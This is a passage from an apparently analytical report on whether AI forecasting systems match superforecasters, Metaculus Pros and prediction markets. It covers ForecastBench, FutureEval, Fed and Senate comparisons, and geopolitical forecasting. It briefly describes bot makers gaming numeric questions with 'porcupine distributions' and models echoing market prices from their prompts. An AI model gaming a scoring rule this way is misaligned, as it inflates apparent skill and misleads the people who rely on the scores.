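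Good Judgment's other evidence against parity is thin. It reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, but it describes the sample as small and has not published it. It also cites the "large margin" by which Metaculus Pros had beaten bots, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that this margin has since shrunk to 0.26 points per question, well within chance.

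### The 2026 panel

In July the institute promised another round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that forecasters answer with a range of values. By early December it had published no results from that round. Alexander, writing on 19 November after talking to people at the institute, still relied on the July announcement.

If the new panel and the current machines answer the same questions on the same day, they can be compared directly, without the errors of a chain of comparisons. Shared questions also remove much of the luck, because a surprising outcome hurts both sides. Sample size could still be a problem. If the institute again gives the panel 90 market questions, and about 57 of them take two years to resolve, the first results will rest mainly on short-range dataset questions, where machines are strongest.

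Good Judgment expects that repeating the 2024 design would update the comparison without fixing the flaw. It would prefer an open, continuing contest in which humans and machines publicly revise their forecasts on topics that governments and companies choose, over several time horizons and in several question formats. Its 24 July post ended by asking interested parties to come forward.

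## Whether machine forecasters add anything to market prices

The parity announcement relied heavily on ForecastBench's market questions, which a forecaster can do well on without any insight into the events. Forecasters see the platform's price, and prices on busy markets are usually accurate, so repeating them gives a good score. Since anyone can read a market price, a machine is useful on these questions only if it improves on the price.

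GPT-4.5 mostly repeated the market price it was given. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in October 2025 that the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. GPT-4.5 gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. It outperformed every other model on market questions, including several newer ones. Looking up the current price would have worked even better, since the one in the prompt was ten days old. The institute also ran a leaderboard for plain models that were not given prices, but it warned that more capable models might search for them without being told to.

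### What copying would score

The institute's difficulty adjustment compares each forecaster with the market price on the due date, so a forecaster who submitted that price would get an adjusted score of exactly zero. In the August 2026 reanalysis of the benchmark, Dominus calculated that this zero corresponds to 72.26 on the published Brier Index. The average difficulty of the market questions was 0.07694, and 100 × (1 − √0.07694) is 72.26.

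The prompts gave forecasters an older, less accurate market price instead of the due-date price. On the 3,175 resolved questions for which Dominus had both, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price 0.0767. Adding the difference of 0.0076 to the average difficulty gives 0.0845, which converts to a score of 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.93. Dominus calls this the copier line, because it is about what a forecaster would score by submitting the price in the prompt unchanged. Superforecasters scored 4.67 points above it and Cassi's best entry 5.67. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 were at or below the line, so about three quarters would have done as well or better by copying the price.

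### Testing 527 forecasters at once

Dominus also tested which gaps could be due to chance, using 423,396 resolved market forecasts from the institute's public files. The test used 2,000 bootstrap samples for each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions.

Running so many tests produces false winners, because a forecaster exactly as good as the price still has a 2.5 percent chance of looking significantly better at the usual threshold. In the results, 437 entries were clearly worse than the price, which left 90 that might be equal to it. If all 90 were, about two would look significantly better by luck alone. The two that did were Cassi's best entry (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017).

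The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sets a stricter threshold when few results look significant. With 527 tests and a 5 percent limit on false findings, a single winner needs a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. Two winners both need p-values below twice that, and so on. After the correction, no entry was significantly better than the market price, and 442 were significantly worse.

The first of those results is partly a product of the method. With 2,000 samples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0005, so one outstanding entry could not have passed alone, and at least six would have had to reach that minimum together. Cassi's p-value of 0.004 was too high in any case.

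A bigger problem is that Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the due-date price. An entry that copied the older price it was shown would trail the due-date price by about 0.0076, which could count as significantly worse over thousands of questions. The figure of 442 therefore overstates how many entries failed to match the price in their prompts. Using the due-date price probably also understates how far Cassi and the superforecasters were ahead of the older price.

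Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for the superforecasters and Cassi because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's reference point since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had the top score on largely the same questions, so any luck that put Cassi first also made its p-value smaller.

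### Resemblance is not proof of copying

The institute runs its own plain models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 30 such pairs and found that including the price improved the score in 29 of them, by a median of about 16 index points. Without the price, the models typically scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50 percent. With it they scored 68.1, which is still below the copier line, so on average the models' changes to the price made it less accurate.

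Other entries also track the market closely. Among 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation with the market price above 0.95, and 9 of those were above 0.99. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the price on 67 percent of its questions.

Dominus warns that such figures do not show how an entry reached its forecasts. Outside teams do not publish their prompts, and a system could use the price it was given, look up a newer one or arrive at the same number independently. Half of these questions also had prices within five points of 0 or 100 percent, where agreement is easy.

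Cassi's system checks its forecasts against market prices, but copying alone cannot explain its score of −0.0220, because a perfect copy of even the due-date price would have scored zero. The superforecasters also used prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

### Interest-rate decisions

US Federal Reserve decisions are a hard test for anyone trying to beat a market, because traders follow them so closely. Fortune (2026) covers a working paper in which the prediction market Kalshi's forecasts of Fed decisions had no errors over the period studied. Much of Kalshi's advantage over other forecasters came from one meeting, in September 2024, when the Fed cut rates by more than many of them expected.

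In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on Fed decisions, using a backtest that covered decisions from November 2024 and controlled for the model's knowledge cutoff. Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' predictions, reports that the machine matched the market but did not beat it. The newspaper concluded that the system lacked the judgment to see where the market was wrong. The system's explanations suggest that it tied because it relied on market prices. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and before the September 2025 meeting it listed Polymarket and a tracker based on futures prices as its starting points.

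The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covered only about fourteen decisions. That is too few to rule out a small edge for either side. Bridgewater's live test had the same problem with its 64 markets.

Good Judgment also claims that superforecasters beat the market, and gives the September 2025 meeting as an example. The superforecasters stayed at 100 percent for a cut while the market was in the low 90s and the machine fell below 90. The cut happened, but the company chose the example. The gain was also small, because a 92 percent forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, compared with 0 for a 100 percent forecast.

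The Financial Times's own tracking is better evidence, although Good Judgment chose which parts of it to publicise. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports the newspaper's finding that superforecasters were 30 percent more accurate than futures markets on Fed decisions in 2024–2025. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes a later article by the newspaper's Joel Suss, who wrote that superforecasters were still ahead.

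Good Judgment's own comparison, *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, covers four central banks. Across 1,756 daily forecasts, superforecasters had an average score of 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159 (lower is better). Forecasts for the same meeting change little from day to day, so the effective sample is much smaller than 1,756. Still, if the superforecasters' lead is real, a machine that only matches the market is behind them on this topic.

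### Sixteen Senate races

Good Judgment made another comparison with a market, again without a machine, for the 2026 midterm elections. It compared superforecasters' forecasts with Polymarket's prices for 16 US Senate races on 2 November, the day before the vote. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. The company published these scores before Alaska had a result and assumed that the Democrat, Mary Peltola, would win. *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) reports that she did, so the scores needed no correction.

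A lead of 0.015 per race adds up to about 0.24 over 16 races. Five races account for all of it:

| Race, won by the Democrat | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Superforecasters' lead in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

In all five races, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. Polymarket did slightly better across the other eleven races combined, and its forecasts were closer to the results in Alaska, Maine and Nebraska.

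The races were not independent, because a national swing moves many of them in the same direction. Morris (2026) reports in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* that Democrats won or were projected to win 255 to 260 House seats, and that Morris's own model, which was among the most confident of Democratic victories, also beat the prediction markets. In a better year for Republicans, the same lean toward Democrats would have made both Morris's model and the superforecasters less accurate. The 16 races are therefore closer to one or two observations than to 16, so the result is weak evidence that superforecasters can beat Polymarket on elections.

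How hard a market is to beat also depends on how close the event is. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis which found that markets did no better than polling-based forecasts for most of the campaign, but outperformed them near Election Day, when polls and forecasts had become stale.

### Trading profits

A forecaster who regularly makes money in a market must know or do something that the price does not reflect. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported that the founder of one AI forecasting company said its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder said their company was beating the stock market by 25 percent with a market-neutral portfolio, which balances its bets so that gains do not depend on the overall market rising. This founder claimed similar margins on Kalshi and Polymarket. The blog's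 author believed both founders but acknowledged that the stock-market result could be luck.

Turning $35 into $2 million takes almost 16 doublings. If 65,536 people each bet $35 on 16 fair coin tosses, staking everything each time, one of them on average would finish with about $2.3 million. The winner might well give a talk about it, and the audience would not hear from the people who lost. A system that places hundreds of small bets a week is much less likely to get such a result by chance, but outsiders cannot tell which kind of betting produced the money without seeing the trades.

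Even a real profit may be weak evidence of average accuracy. A trader can skip every market whose price looks right, whereas ForecastBench scores a forecaster on all its questions. If a contract that pays $1 costs 40 cents and the event has a 50 percent chance, the buyer earns 10 cents on average, a 25 percent return. A trader can profit by finding a few such mistakes among thousands of prices. A trader can also profit without forecasting, for example by buying Yes for 40 cents on one platform and No for 55 cents on another under identical resolution criteria, which guarantees $1 for 95 cents.

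Astral Codex Ten suggests that speed and diligence explain much of the bots' success, since a person may need hours to find and analyse one mispriced market, and others may correct the price first. The founder who reported the $2 million did not expect to repeat that profit, because the system had already taken most of the easy profits and similar bots were competing for the rest. If so, Kalshi's prices already reflect some machine forecasting and will be harder for future machines to beat.

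An audited record would list every trade since the first deposit, in every account the company had used, with the time, price, stake and fees. This would stop a company from reporting only its good months or its best account. The record would also need the probability the system gave before each trade, to connect profit with forecasting skill. An auditor could then compare the system's Brier score with that of the market price at the same moment, and separate results on wars and elections from those on sports and arbitrage. Audits of successful companies would still miss the ones that lost their money and closed, so the fairest test would enrol companies before they start trading.

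### Improving a forecast without beating it

A machine forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still improve the market's forecasts when the two are combined. Suppose a market gives 60 percent to each of 100 events, and 60 of them happen, for a Brier score of 0.24. A model raises half of these forecasts to 90 percent, and 35 of those 50 events happen. It lowers the other half to 30 percent, and 25 of those 50 happen. The model moved each group in the right direction but three times too far, so its Brier score is 0.27, worse than the market's. Moving only a third of the way from the market price to the model's forecast gives 70 and 50 percent, which match how often the events in each group happened, and the score falls to 0.23.

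Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, worked out the general rule. If *g* is the existing forecast, *f* the model's forecast and *o* the outcome, the blend is *g* + *λ*(*f* − *g*), where *λ* is how far to move toward the model. The best value is

*λ* = −E[(*f* − *g*)(*g* − *o*)] / E[(*f* − *g*)²]

where E means the average over many questions. The model helps if it tends to be above the existing forecast when that forecast is too low and below it when it is too high. In the example, the numerator is 0.03 and the denominator 0.09, so *λ* is one third.

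Four freely available language models made forecasts on 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions that already had forecasts from markets, crowds and simple statistical models. The language models saw neither those forecasts nor any news. After calibration, the best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, 25 percent worse than the existing forecasts at 0.0757. A blend of model and existing forecasts, with weights learned only from questions that had already resolved, scored 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35 percent over the existing forecasts (95 percent interval, 1.8 to 4.9 percent). Recalibrating the existing forecasts by the same method, without any model, reached only 0.0756, so the gain did not come from calibration alone.

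The benefit depended heavily on the source of the existing forecast:

| Source | Questions | Existing forecast | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| Crowd forecasts in ForecastBench's data | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 |
| INFER, a forecasting platform | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |
| Statistical forecasts of ACLED conflict counts | 72 | 0.1549 | 0.1491 |

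The Polymarket and ACLED gains could easily be due to chance, because there were so few questions. Across the markets and crowds, the blend moved an average of 20 percent of the way toward the models in the quarter of questions with the fewest participants, but only 3 percent in the quarter with the most. Machines may therefore help most on obscure questions that attract few traders, although Tiwari and colleagues point out that the number of participants is not a direct measure of accuracy.

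The team also repeated the forecasts with the existing forecast in the prompt, as ForecastBench does. The models' average score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979, but the maximum gain from blending fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007, because the models had moved closer to the existing forecast and had less to add to it. A leaderboard that shows forecasters the price can therefore give a model a better score for forecasts that are less useful to someone who already has that price.

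Leakage is a particular danger in these backtests, because a model that remembers an outcome can correct the market's errors and inflate the blend's gain. The researchers used questions dated at least 31 days after each model's stated cutoff. But OpenAI released its two models in August 2025, fourteen months after the cutoff the study assumed for them, so some of the questions had resolved before the models came out. A later set of 1,173 questions, from 26 February 2026 onward, avoids that problem. The blend's gain there was almost as large, at 0.0023 Brier points against 0.0025, but its 95 percent interval, from −0.0004 to 0.0049, included zero.

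## Metaculus: bots against professional forecasters on the same questions

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid two weaknesses of ForecastBench: a human baseline that dates from 2024, and questions that come with a market price to copy. Ten Metaculus Pros and the ten best bots forecast the same questions at the same time, and neither group sees the other's forecasts. The Pros won three of the first four seasons by statistically significant margins. In spring and summer 2026 they were still ahead, but by a margin so small that luck could easily explain it.

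### How the contest works

The main bot tournament runs three times a year, with $50,000 in prizes each time. During the spring 2026 season, from 7 January to 15 April, Metaculus released a new question every two hours and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer it. The season produced 297 scored questions on subjects from elections and geopolitics to sport. Some required a number, such as the average US petrol price in April, or a choice among several options.

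The Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions, a near-random sample of each week's set. They had three days for each question, could see each other's forecasts and could discuss them in the comments. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period. Metaculus scores the forecasts that stand when a question closes, so both sides could use the same news. The Pros had time to revise and colleagues they had worked with before, both of which the ForecastBench panel mostly lacked.

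Professional forecasters can use AI in their research, so the contest compares bots with people who have access to AI tools. Some of the professionals told Metaculus in 2025 that learning to work as a team had helped them more than the tools had.

Metaculus chooses the bot team by ranking all the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten. In spring, it ranked them on 198 scored questions. Choosing the top ten on the questions that both bots and Pros answered would have favoured bots that got lucky on those questions. Cassi's bot and one called jonahSingerbot ranked fourth and sixth among the bots on these shared questions but were not on the team because they had not qualified.

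Metaculus then merges each team's ten forecasts into one. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the median. For multiple choice, it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent, and for a numeric question, it averages the ten probability distributions. Metaculus does not weight or extremize the forecasts, so neither team's score shows the best result its members' forecasts could produce.

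### The head-to-head score

On each question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(*b* / *h*)

where *b* is the probability that the bot team gave to what happened and *h* is the probability that the Pro team gave to it. Suppose the bots put an event at 80 percent and the Pros put it at 60. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points. If it does not happen, the bots gave 20 percent to the actual outcome and the Pros gave 40, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about −69. Zero means that the two teams did equally well.

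An average score of −20 means the bots gave the true outcomes about 18 percent less probability than the Pros did, as a geometric mean. Near zero, each point corresponds to a relative difference of about one percent in probability.

### Six seasons

Metaculus has published these results for the bot team:

| Season | Average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
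| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

The series skips autumn 2025, when the bots competed only with each other.

During the first year the bots seemed to be falling further behind. Part of the reason may be that Metaculus added multiple-choice and numeric questions in 2025, which were hard for bots. But the bots also did worse on yes-or-no questions, the only type used in the 2024 seasons. They scored −14.8 on those in the second quarter of 2025, worse than either 2024 result. The Pros may also have improved as they got used to working together.

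The bots were probably improving too. Metaculus kept entering a simple bot that ran GPT-4o with nearly the same prompt, and it fell from 4th of 55 to 82nd of 96 over the four seasons, probably because its rivals got stronger. But a similar bot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a more erratic record, and ranks also depend on how many newcomers join. Metaculus points out that the intervals in the first four seasons overlap so much that the true gap could have been about −15 throughout.

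The change between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is much clearer. The two intervals do not overlap, and the improvement of 18.8 points is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The Pros had more time per question in 2026, three days instead of two. Three of Metaculus's simple bots made the 2025 bot team but none made the 2026 team, so the bots the Pros faced had become stronger.

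The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weak evidence of further progress toward the Pros. Wilson reports two-sided p-values of 0.935 for the summer gap and 0.784 for the change since spring. Metaculus published a one-sided p-value of 0.247 for the spring gap, which is equivalent to about 0.49 in a two-sided test. The summer gap of 0.26 and its p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring, so the summer score is less precise. Pooling the two seasons, with more weight on spring because it is more precise, gives an average of about −1.0 and an interval from about −4 to 2.

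Many statements about the contest were out of date when people made them. Metaculus's synthesis of its own research, *AI Forecasting in 2026*, reported in May that the Pros had beaten the bots in every comparison to date and led by a large margin. Good Judgment used the same claim against ForecastBench's parity announcement in July. The claim was a fair account of the published record, but the most recent published comparison at that time covered the second quarter of 2025, so the bots it described were about a year old. The spring 2026 tournament had closed in April, but its results came out on 2 September, in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026).

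### How many questions would settle it

The spring gap could be due to luck, but Metaculus warns against reading the result as a tie. The result does limit how large the gap could plausibly be. If the Pros typically gave 80 percent probability to the outcomes that occurred, the spring interval means that the bots typically gave them between 76 and 82 percent. That range includes a small lead for either side, but a lead for the Pros like those of 2025 is well outside it.

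A much larger contest would be needed to find out who is ahead. The spring interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the average, and that margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Suppose that the Pros are truly better by 1.25 points. For the interval to just exclude zero, the margin would have to fall to 1.25, which takes

99 × (3.62 / 1.25)² ≈ 830 questions.

At 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take almost three years of tournaments. By then the bots would be running on different models, so the result would apply to a mixture of systems, most of them obsolete.

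Even 830 questions would give only about a 50 percent chance of detecting the gap, because luck makes the measured gap smaller than the true one about half the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 1,700 questions. If the true gap were only the 0.26 points measured in summer, the contest would need nearly 600 times as many questions as it had that season for the interval to just exclude zero. A gap that small would hardly matter to anyone using the forecasts.

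These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but some probably are not. Metaculus gives less weight to some linked questions when it ranks the bots, but it gives full weight to every question that the Pros answer, so the true interval may be wider than the published one. The main obstacle to a bigger test is the Pros' time, since the bots already answer three times as many questions.

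### Winning more questions without being more accurate

The Pros did better than the bots on 64 percent of the shared questions in spring. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split this lopsided would happen about one time in a hundred. But the average score was close to zero, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

This can happen if the Pros are slightly bolder. Suppose the Pros give each of a series of events a 95 percent chance and the bots give each 90 percent. The bots lose 5.4 points each time an event happens and gain 69 each time one does not, so one surprise cancels about 13 expected outcomes. If 93 percent of the events happen, the two teams finish about level, although the Pros have won 93 percent of the questions. The share of questions won is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, and the average head-to-head score is a better one.

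The same example shows why the average is so noisy. A few surprises can decide a season, and which team benefits from them depends partly on luck.

### Results by question type

Bots improved on all three types of question between 2025 and 2026, and in spring 2026 they led on one of them:

| Question type | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 (55 questions) | −2.51 (63 questions) |
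| Multiple choice | −32.9 (17 questions) | −5.02 (9 questions) |
| Numeric | −23.2 (21 questions) | 3.47 (21 questions) |

The spring figure for numeric questions covers those with a continuous scale and leaves out six others.

If scores on the 63 yes-or-no questions varied as much as spring scores did overall, the average score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4.5 points, so even that result is compatible with a small lead for the bots. The multiple-choice result comes from only nine questions and is almost no evidence of which side forecasts better.

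The bots' lead on numeric questions may be partly due to the format. Forecasters answer these questions with a full probability distribution, which bots submit through a programming interface and people shape by clicking on a screen. Some bot makers exploited this on questions whose answer had to be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. They put all the probability on whole numbers and none on the decimals between them, which raised their scores without any better knowledge of the outcome. Metaculus calls this a "porcupine distribution" and converts such questions to a different format when it notices the problem.

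Metaculus also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's stated range, so bots are not penalized for their worst answers. The same rule applies to people, but they are less likely to try to submit such forecasts.

The yes-or-no result is the most relevant to geopolitics, because questions about wars, treaties and changes of government usually take that form. The bots' deficit on yes-or-no questions was twice their overall deficit. Metaculus breaks down the team scores by question type, not topic, so the contest has no separate result for geopolitical questions.

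### Individuals and teams

Metaculus also ranks individual Pros and bots on the shared questions. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In spring 2026, Pros took nine of the top ten places, and the bots GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas finished 10th and 11th, just above the lowest-ranked Pro. By summer, according to Wilson, Pros held the top four places but only six of the top ten.

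These individual rankings make the bots look further behind than the team scores do, partly because the bots worked separately, while each Pro could read the other nine forecasts before the question closed. One Pro's forecast may therefore already reflect much of what the others knew.

The ranking also uses total points, which penalises bots that miss questions. Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions in spring. It averaged 23.2 points, more than six of the ten Pros, but finished 15th. Because it answered so few questions, the 95 percent interval for its average ran from 11 to 35. The average may therefore overstate its skill as much as the rank understates it.

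Combining the forecasts of a few bots narrows their gap with the Pro team. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams did worse as they grew beyond ten bots, and the decline was clear by 30. In summer, the team of ten scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Weaker bots hurt the team's forecast because the median follows the majority. Suppose ten strong bots put an event at between 85 and 95 percent, with a median of 90, and 20 weaker bots, which have found less of the news, put it at between 50 and 75. The median of all 30 is about 69 percent. If the event happens, the team scores 27 points less than the strong bots would have scored alone. A crowd of bots therefore needs a qualifying round, or weights based on past accuracy, more than it needs extra bots.

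Seven of the ten best bot makers in spring were hobbyists, including two of the top three, so the contest mainly measures what a skilled person can build from commercial models. Well-funded developers might do better, but the evidence is mixed, since the companies Mantic and Cassi finished fourth and sixth overall.

### The Metaculus Cups

The best-known results for machines come from a different contest, the Metaculus Cup. This seasonal tournament on the main Metaculus site has about 50 questions, and anyone can enter. The autumn 2026 edition runs from 28 August to 1 January and has $5,000 in prizes. Bots may compete but are not eligible for the prizes.

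Bots have climbed the standings quickly. In summer 2025, Mantic's bot came eighth in a cup of 60 questions. *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future* (Booth, 2025), in the Guardian, reported this as a win over scores of enthusiasts and several professionals. In the spring 2026 cup, the company Preseen's bot came third behind two people, according to Astral Codex Ten. On 20 August, with the summer cup still under way, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588. Bots from Cassi and Mantic were fourth and fifth, and bots held five of the top ten places.

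Those August standings come from de Neufville, who works with Preseen and thinks much of the bots' advantage comes from thoroughness. For a cup question on an Ethiopian election, Preseen's bot read Amharic results in the election board's PDFs. For another, on the Pope's travels, it monitored Vatican newsletters. A person could do both, but few would spend the hours on one of 50 questions.

In November, Alexander also cited the cup as part of the evidence for "equal or beat," linking to a September article in The Economist on AI beating some of the best human forecasters. That is a narrower claim, because some of the best forecasters in any cup finish below the leaders, whether those are people or machines.

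De Neufville compares the cups to exhibition matches, and the main reason to agree is that luck affects the results. In the spring bot tournament, the 95 percent interval for a top-ten bot's average score was about 8.5 points wide after 297 questions. Over 50 questions, it would be about 20 points wide. In August, first and fifth place in the summer cup were 128 points apart, or about 2.5 points per question if the scores covered 50 questions. A gap that small cannot show which of the five is the best forecaster. Astral Codex Ten also found that few of the spring top ten forecasters made the top ten again in the summer.

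Headlines about a cup also feature whichever bot did best in it, whereas the bots on the FutureEval team had to qualify on other questions first. Luck helps both bots and people reach the top of a cup, so a high rank shows that a bot belongs among strong forecasters but not how it compares with any particular group of them.

FutureEval also keeps the Pros' forecasts hidden throughout. On the main site, Metaculus reveals the crowd forecast while a question is still open, and that forecast has ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. Metaculus often prevents copying by scoring forecasts at the moment of the reveal, but where it does not, a bot can gain by following the crowd.

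The number of entrants can also make a rank sound better than it is. In the spring 2026 cup, a simple Metaculus bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130, which put it in the top 3 percent. Most entrants answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of them, the bot was also 33rd, in the bottom half.

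## What the evidence shows on war, diplomacy and elections

The main results of the live contests combine questions about wars and elections with questions about football, share prices and the weather, so a machine could match the best humans overall and still trail them on wars. ForecastBench separates dataset questions from market questions, and Metaculus separates questions by format, but neither split shows how machines compare with superforecasters or Metaculus Pros on geopolitical questions alone.

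A separate score for geopolitics would also rest on very few questions. If 25 of the ForecastBench panel's 57 resolved market questions were about geopolitics, the margin of error on the panel's score would grow from 0.017 for all 57 questions to about 0.026 for those 25, which is more than the gap between machines and superforecasters in October 2025. If a third of the 99 questions the Metaculus Pros answered in spring 2026 were about geopolitics, the margin of error would grow from 3.6 points to about 6.3.

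The closest evidence to a direct comparison is a 2024 test by Halawi and colleagues. Their system, which ran on GPT-4, did worse than an ordinary crowd, rather than superforecasters, by 0.045 Brier points on security and defence questions and by 0.030 overall. The remaining evidence is indirect, and some of it predates language models that could forecast.

### Statistical models against people in 2019

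In 2017, IARPA, the agency behind the tournament that produced the superforecasters, announced its Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether machine models could improve on crowds of human forecasters. University-led teams built systems that combined the two, and IARPA's evaluators compared these systems with a control group of people who had no models. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the systems, SAGE, and its results in a trial from April to November 2019.

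The trial had 398 questions, with 547 forecasters in SAGE and 538 in the control group. All of them came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts. The team randomly gave SAGE's forecasters a chart of past data, a chart that also showed a model's forecast, or a version in which they could adjust the model. The models had to run automatically, so engineers could fix bugs but could not choose data or tune a model by hand for a particular question. They sometimes had only a couple of hours' notice of a new data source.

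"Geopolitical" had a broad meaning here. One question in the politics and international relations category asked for the price of petrol in Nairobi in November 2019. About 45 percent of the questions depended on a regular data series like this, and SAGE answered them with standard statistical methods, mainly ARIMA, which predicts the next value of a series from its recent values and its recent errors. It uses the spread of those errors to turn the prediction into probabilities. If the model predicts a price of 100 with a standard error of 5, it gives a probability of about 16 percent to a price below 95, 68 percent to one between 95 and 105, and 16 percent to one above 105.

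On 153 questions that every model forecast, ARIMA and a simple blend of two methods both beat the average person. They did slightly worse than the best combination of forecasts from people who had seen the charts but no model. Part of that gap came from a few very bad forecasts, some caused by faulty data. More elaborate models, including a neural network, did clearly worse than the simple blend.

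For the other 55 percent of the questions, the team tried special models for elections and leaders' resignations, tools that reused the answers to similar past questions, and patterns from a database of political events. These methods either covered very few questions or forecast poorly, so the 2019 models were barely competitive on one-off events.

The full SAGE system had a Brier score of 0.3065 on the 0–2 scale, about 10 percent better than the control group's best result of 0.3398. The team attributed about 97 percent of this advantage to SAGE's own forecasters and its method of combining human forecasts, and the rest to adding the models' forecasts to the final average. The models may also have helped indirectly, because many of SAGE's forecasters saw model forecasts before making their own. On the data-series questions, groups that saw model forecasts produced combined forecasts 6 percent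 better than groups that did not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The people in this trial were paid recruits, not proven forecasters, so beating the average one was a weak test. The same limit applies to a result more favourable to machines. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 52 questions from the competition and 422 from ForecastBench, whose participants were members of the public, and treated every forecast as a plain yes or no. In both datasets the machine alone was right more often than majority votes of up to 15 people. But this scoring treats 51 percent the same as 99 percent, and it discards the careful averaging of probabilities that put SAGE's human crowd ahead of the models. The number 422 matches the dataset forecasts in ForecastBench's 2024 round, so the reanalysis probably left out the market questions, where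 judgement matters more.

### Why a count is easier than a decision

ForecastBench's questions about ACLED conflict counts, such as whether riots in a country will exceed their 30-day average for the past year, can be answered mostly with arithmetic. Suppose a country had 10 riots in each of eleven months and 70 in the twelfth. The average is 15, and only one month in twelve was above it, so the base rate is about 8 percent, far below the 50 percent someone might assume for "more than average." A machine can make this calculation for every country in seconds, check whether recent weeks were unusually violent, and learn from hundreds of earlier questions built on the same template.

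Forecasters of a leader's decision have no long series of similar cases to learn from. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) compares intelligence analysts with psychiatrists, who can draw on thousands of patients with test results and work histories. Statistical models have tied or beaten human judgement in fields like psychiatry since the psychologist Paul Meehl first collected the studies in 1954. An analyst asked about the Syrian civil war can only compare it with earlier civil wars, which are fewer than psychiatric patients and differ more from one another. The Cuban Missile Crisis is a partial precedent for a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine, but circumstances in 2023 were different from those in 1962. Outcomes can also be hard to classify. In 2023, people still disagreed about whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria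 counted as an end to hostilities.

This argument was about statistical models, and only part of it carries over to language models. A language model can read a diplomatic communiqué, suggest comparable cases and reason about a country it has no data series for, which ARIMA models can't do. But it still has only one Syrian civil war to learn from. Leaders also hide their plans, change them in response to opponents, and sometimes have not yet made the decision being forecast.

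"Easier" here means easier for a machine relative to a person, which a low Brier score does not show. In the blending experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, statistical forecasts of ACLED counts scored 0.155, while Polymarket's prices on its own questions scored 0.060. The counts look harder because the questions set a threshold close to the normal level, so both answers are common, whereas many questions about treaties and coups are almost certain to resolve No. Comparing scores across topics therefore reveals little about which topics suit machines unless people have answered the same questions.

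Counts also have weaknesses. Benjamin and colleagues found errors in the series they built from ACLED data. Faults in their own software caused the errors, which were hard to spot without rebuilding a series from its source. A late attempt to predict which data-series questions a model would answer better than the human crowd did only slightly better than chance (0.60, where guessing scores 0.50). A model that extrapolates from past months will also miss the month a war breaks out, which is the one governments most want to know about.

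### Scores by topic

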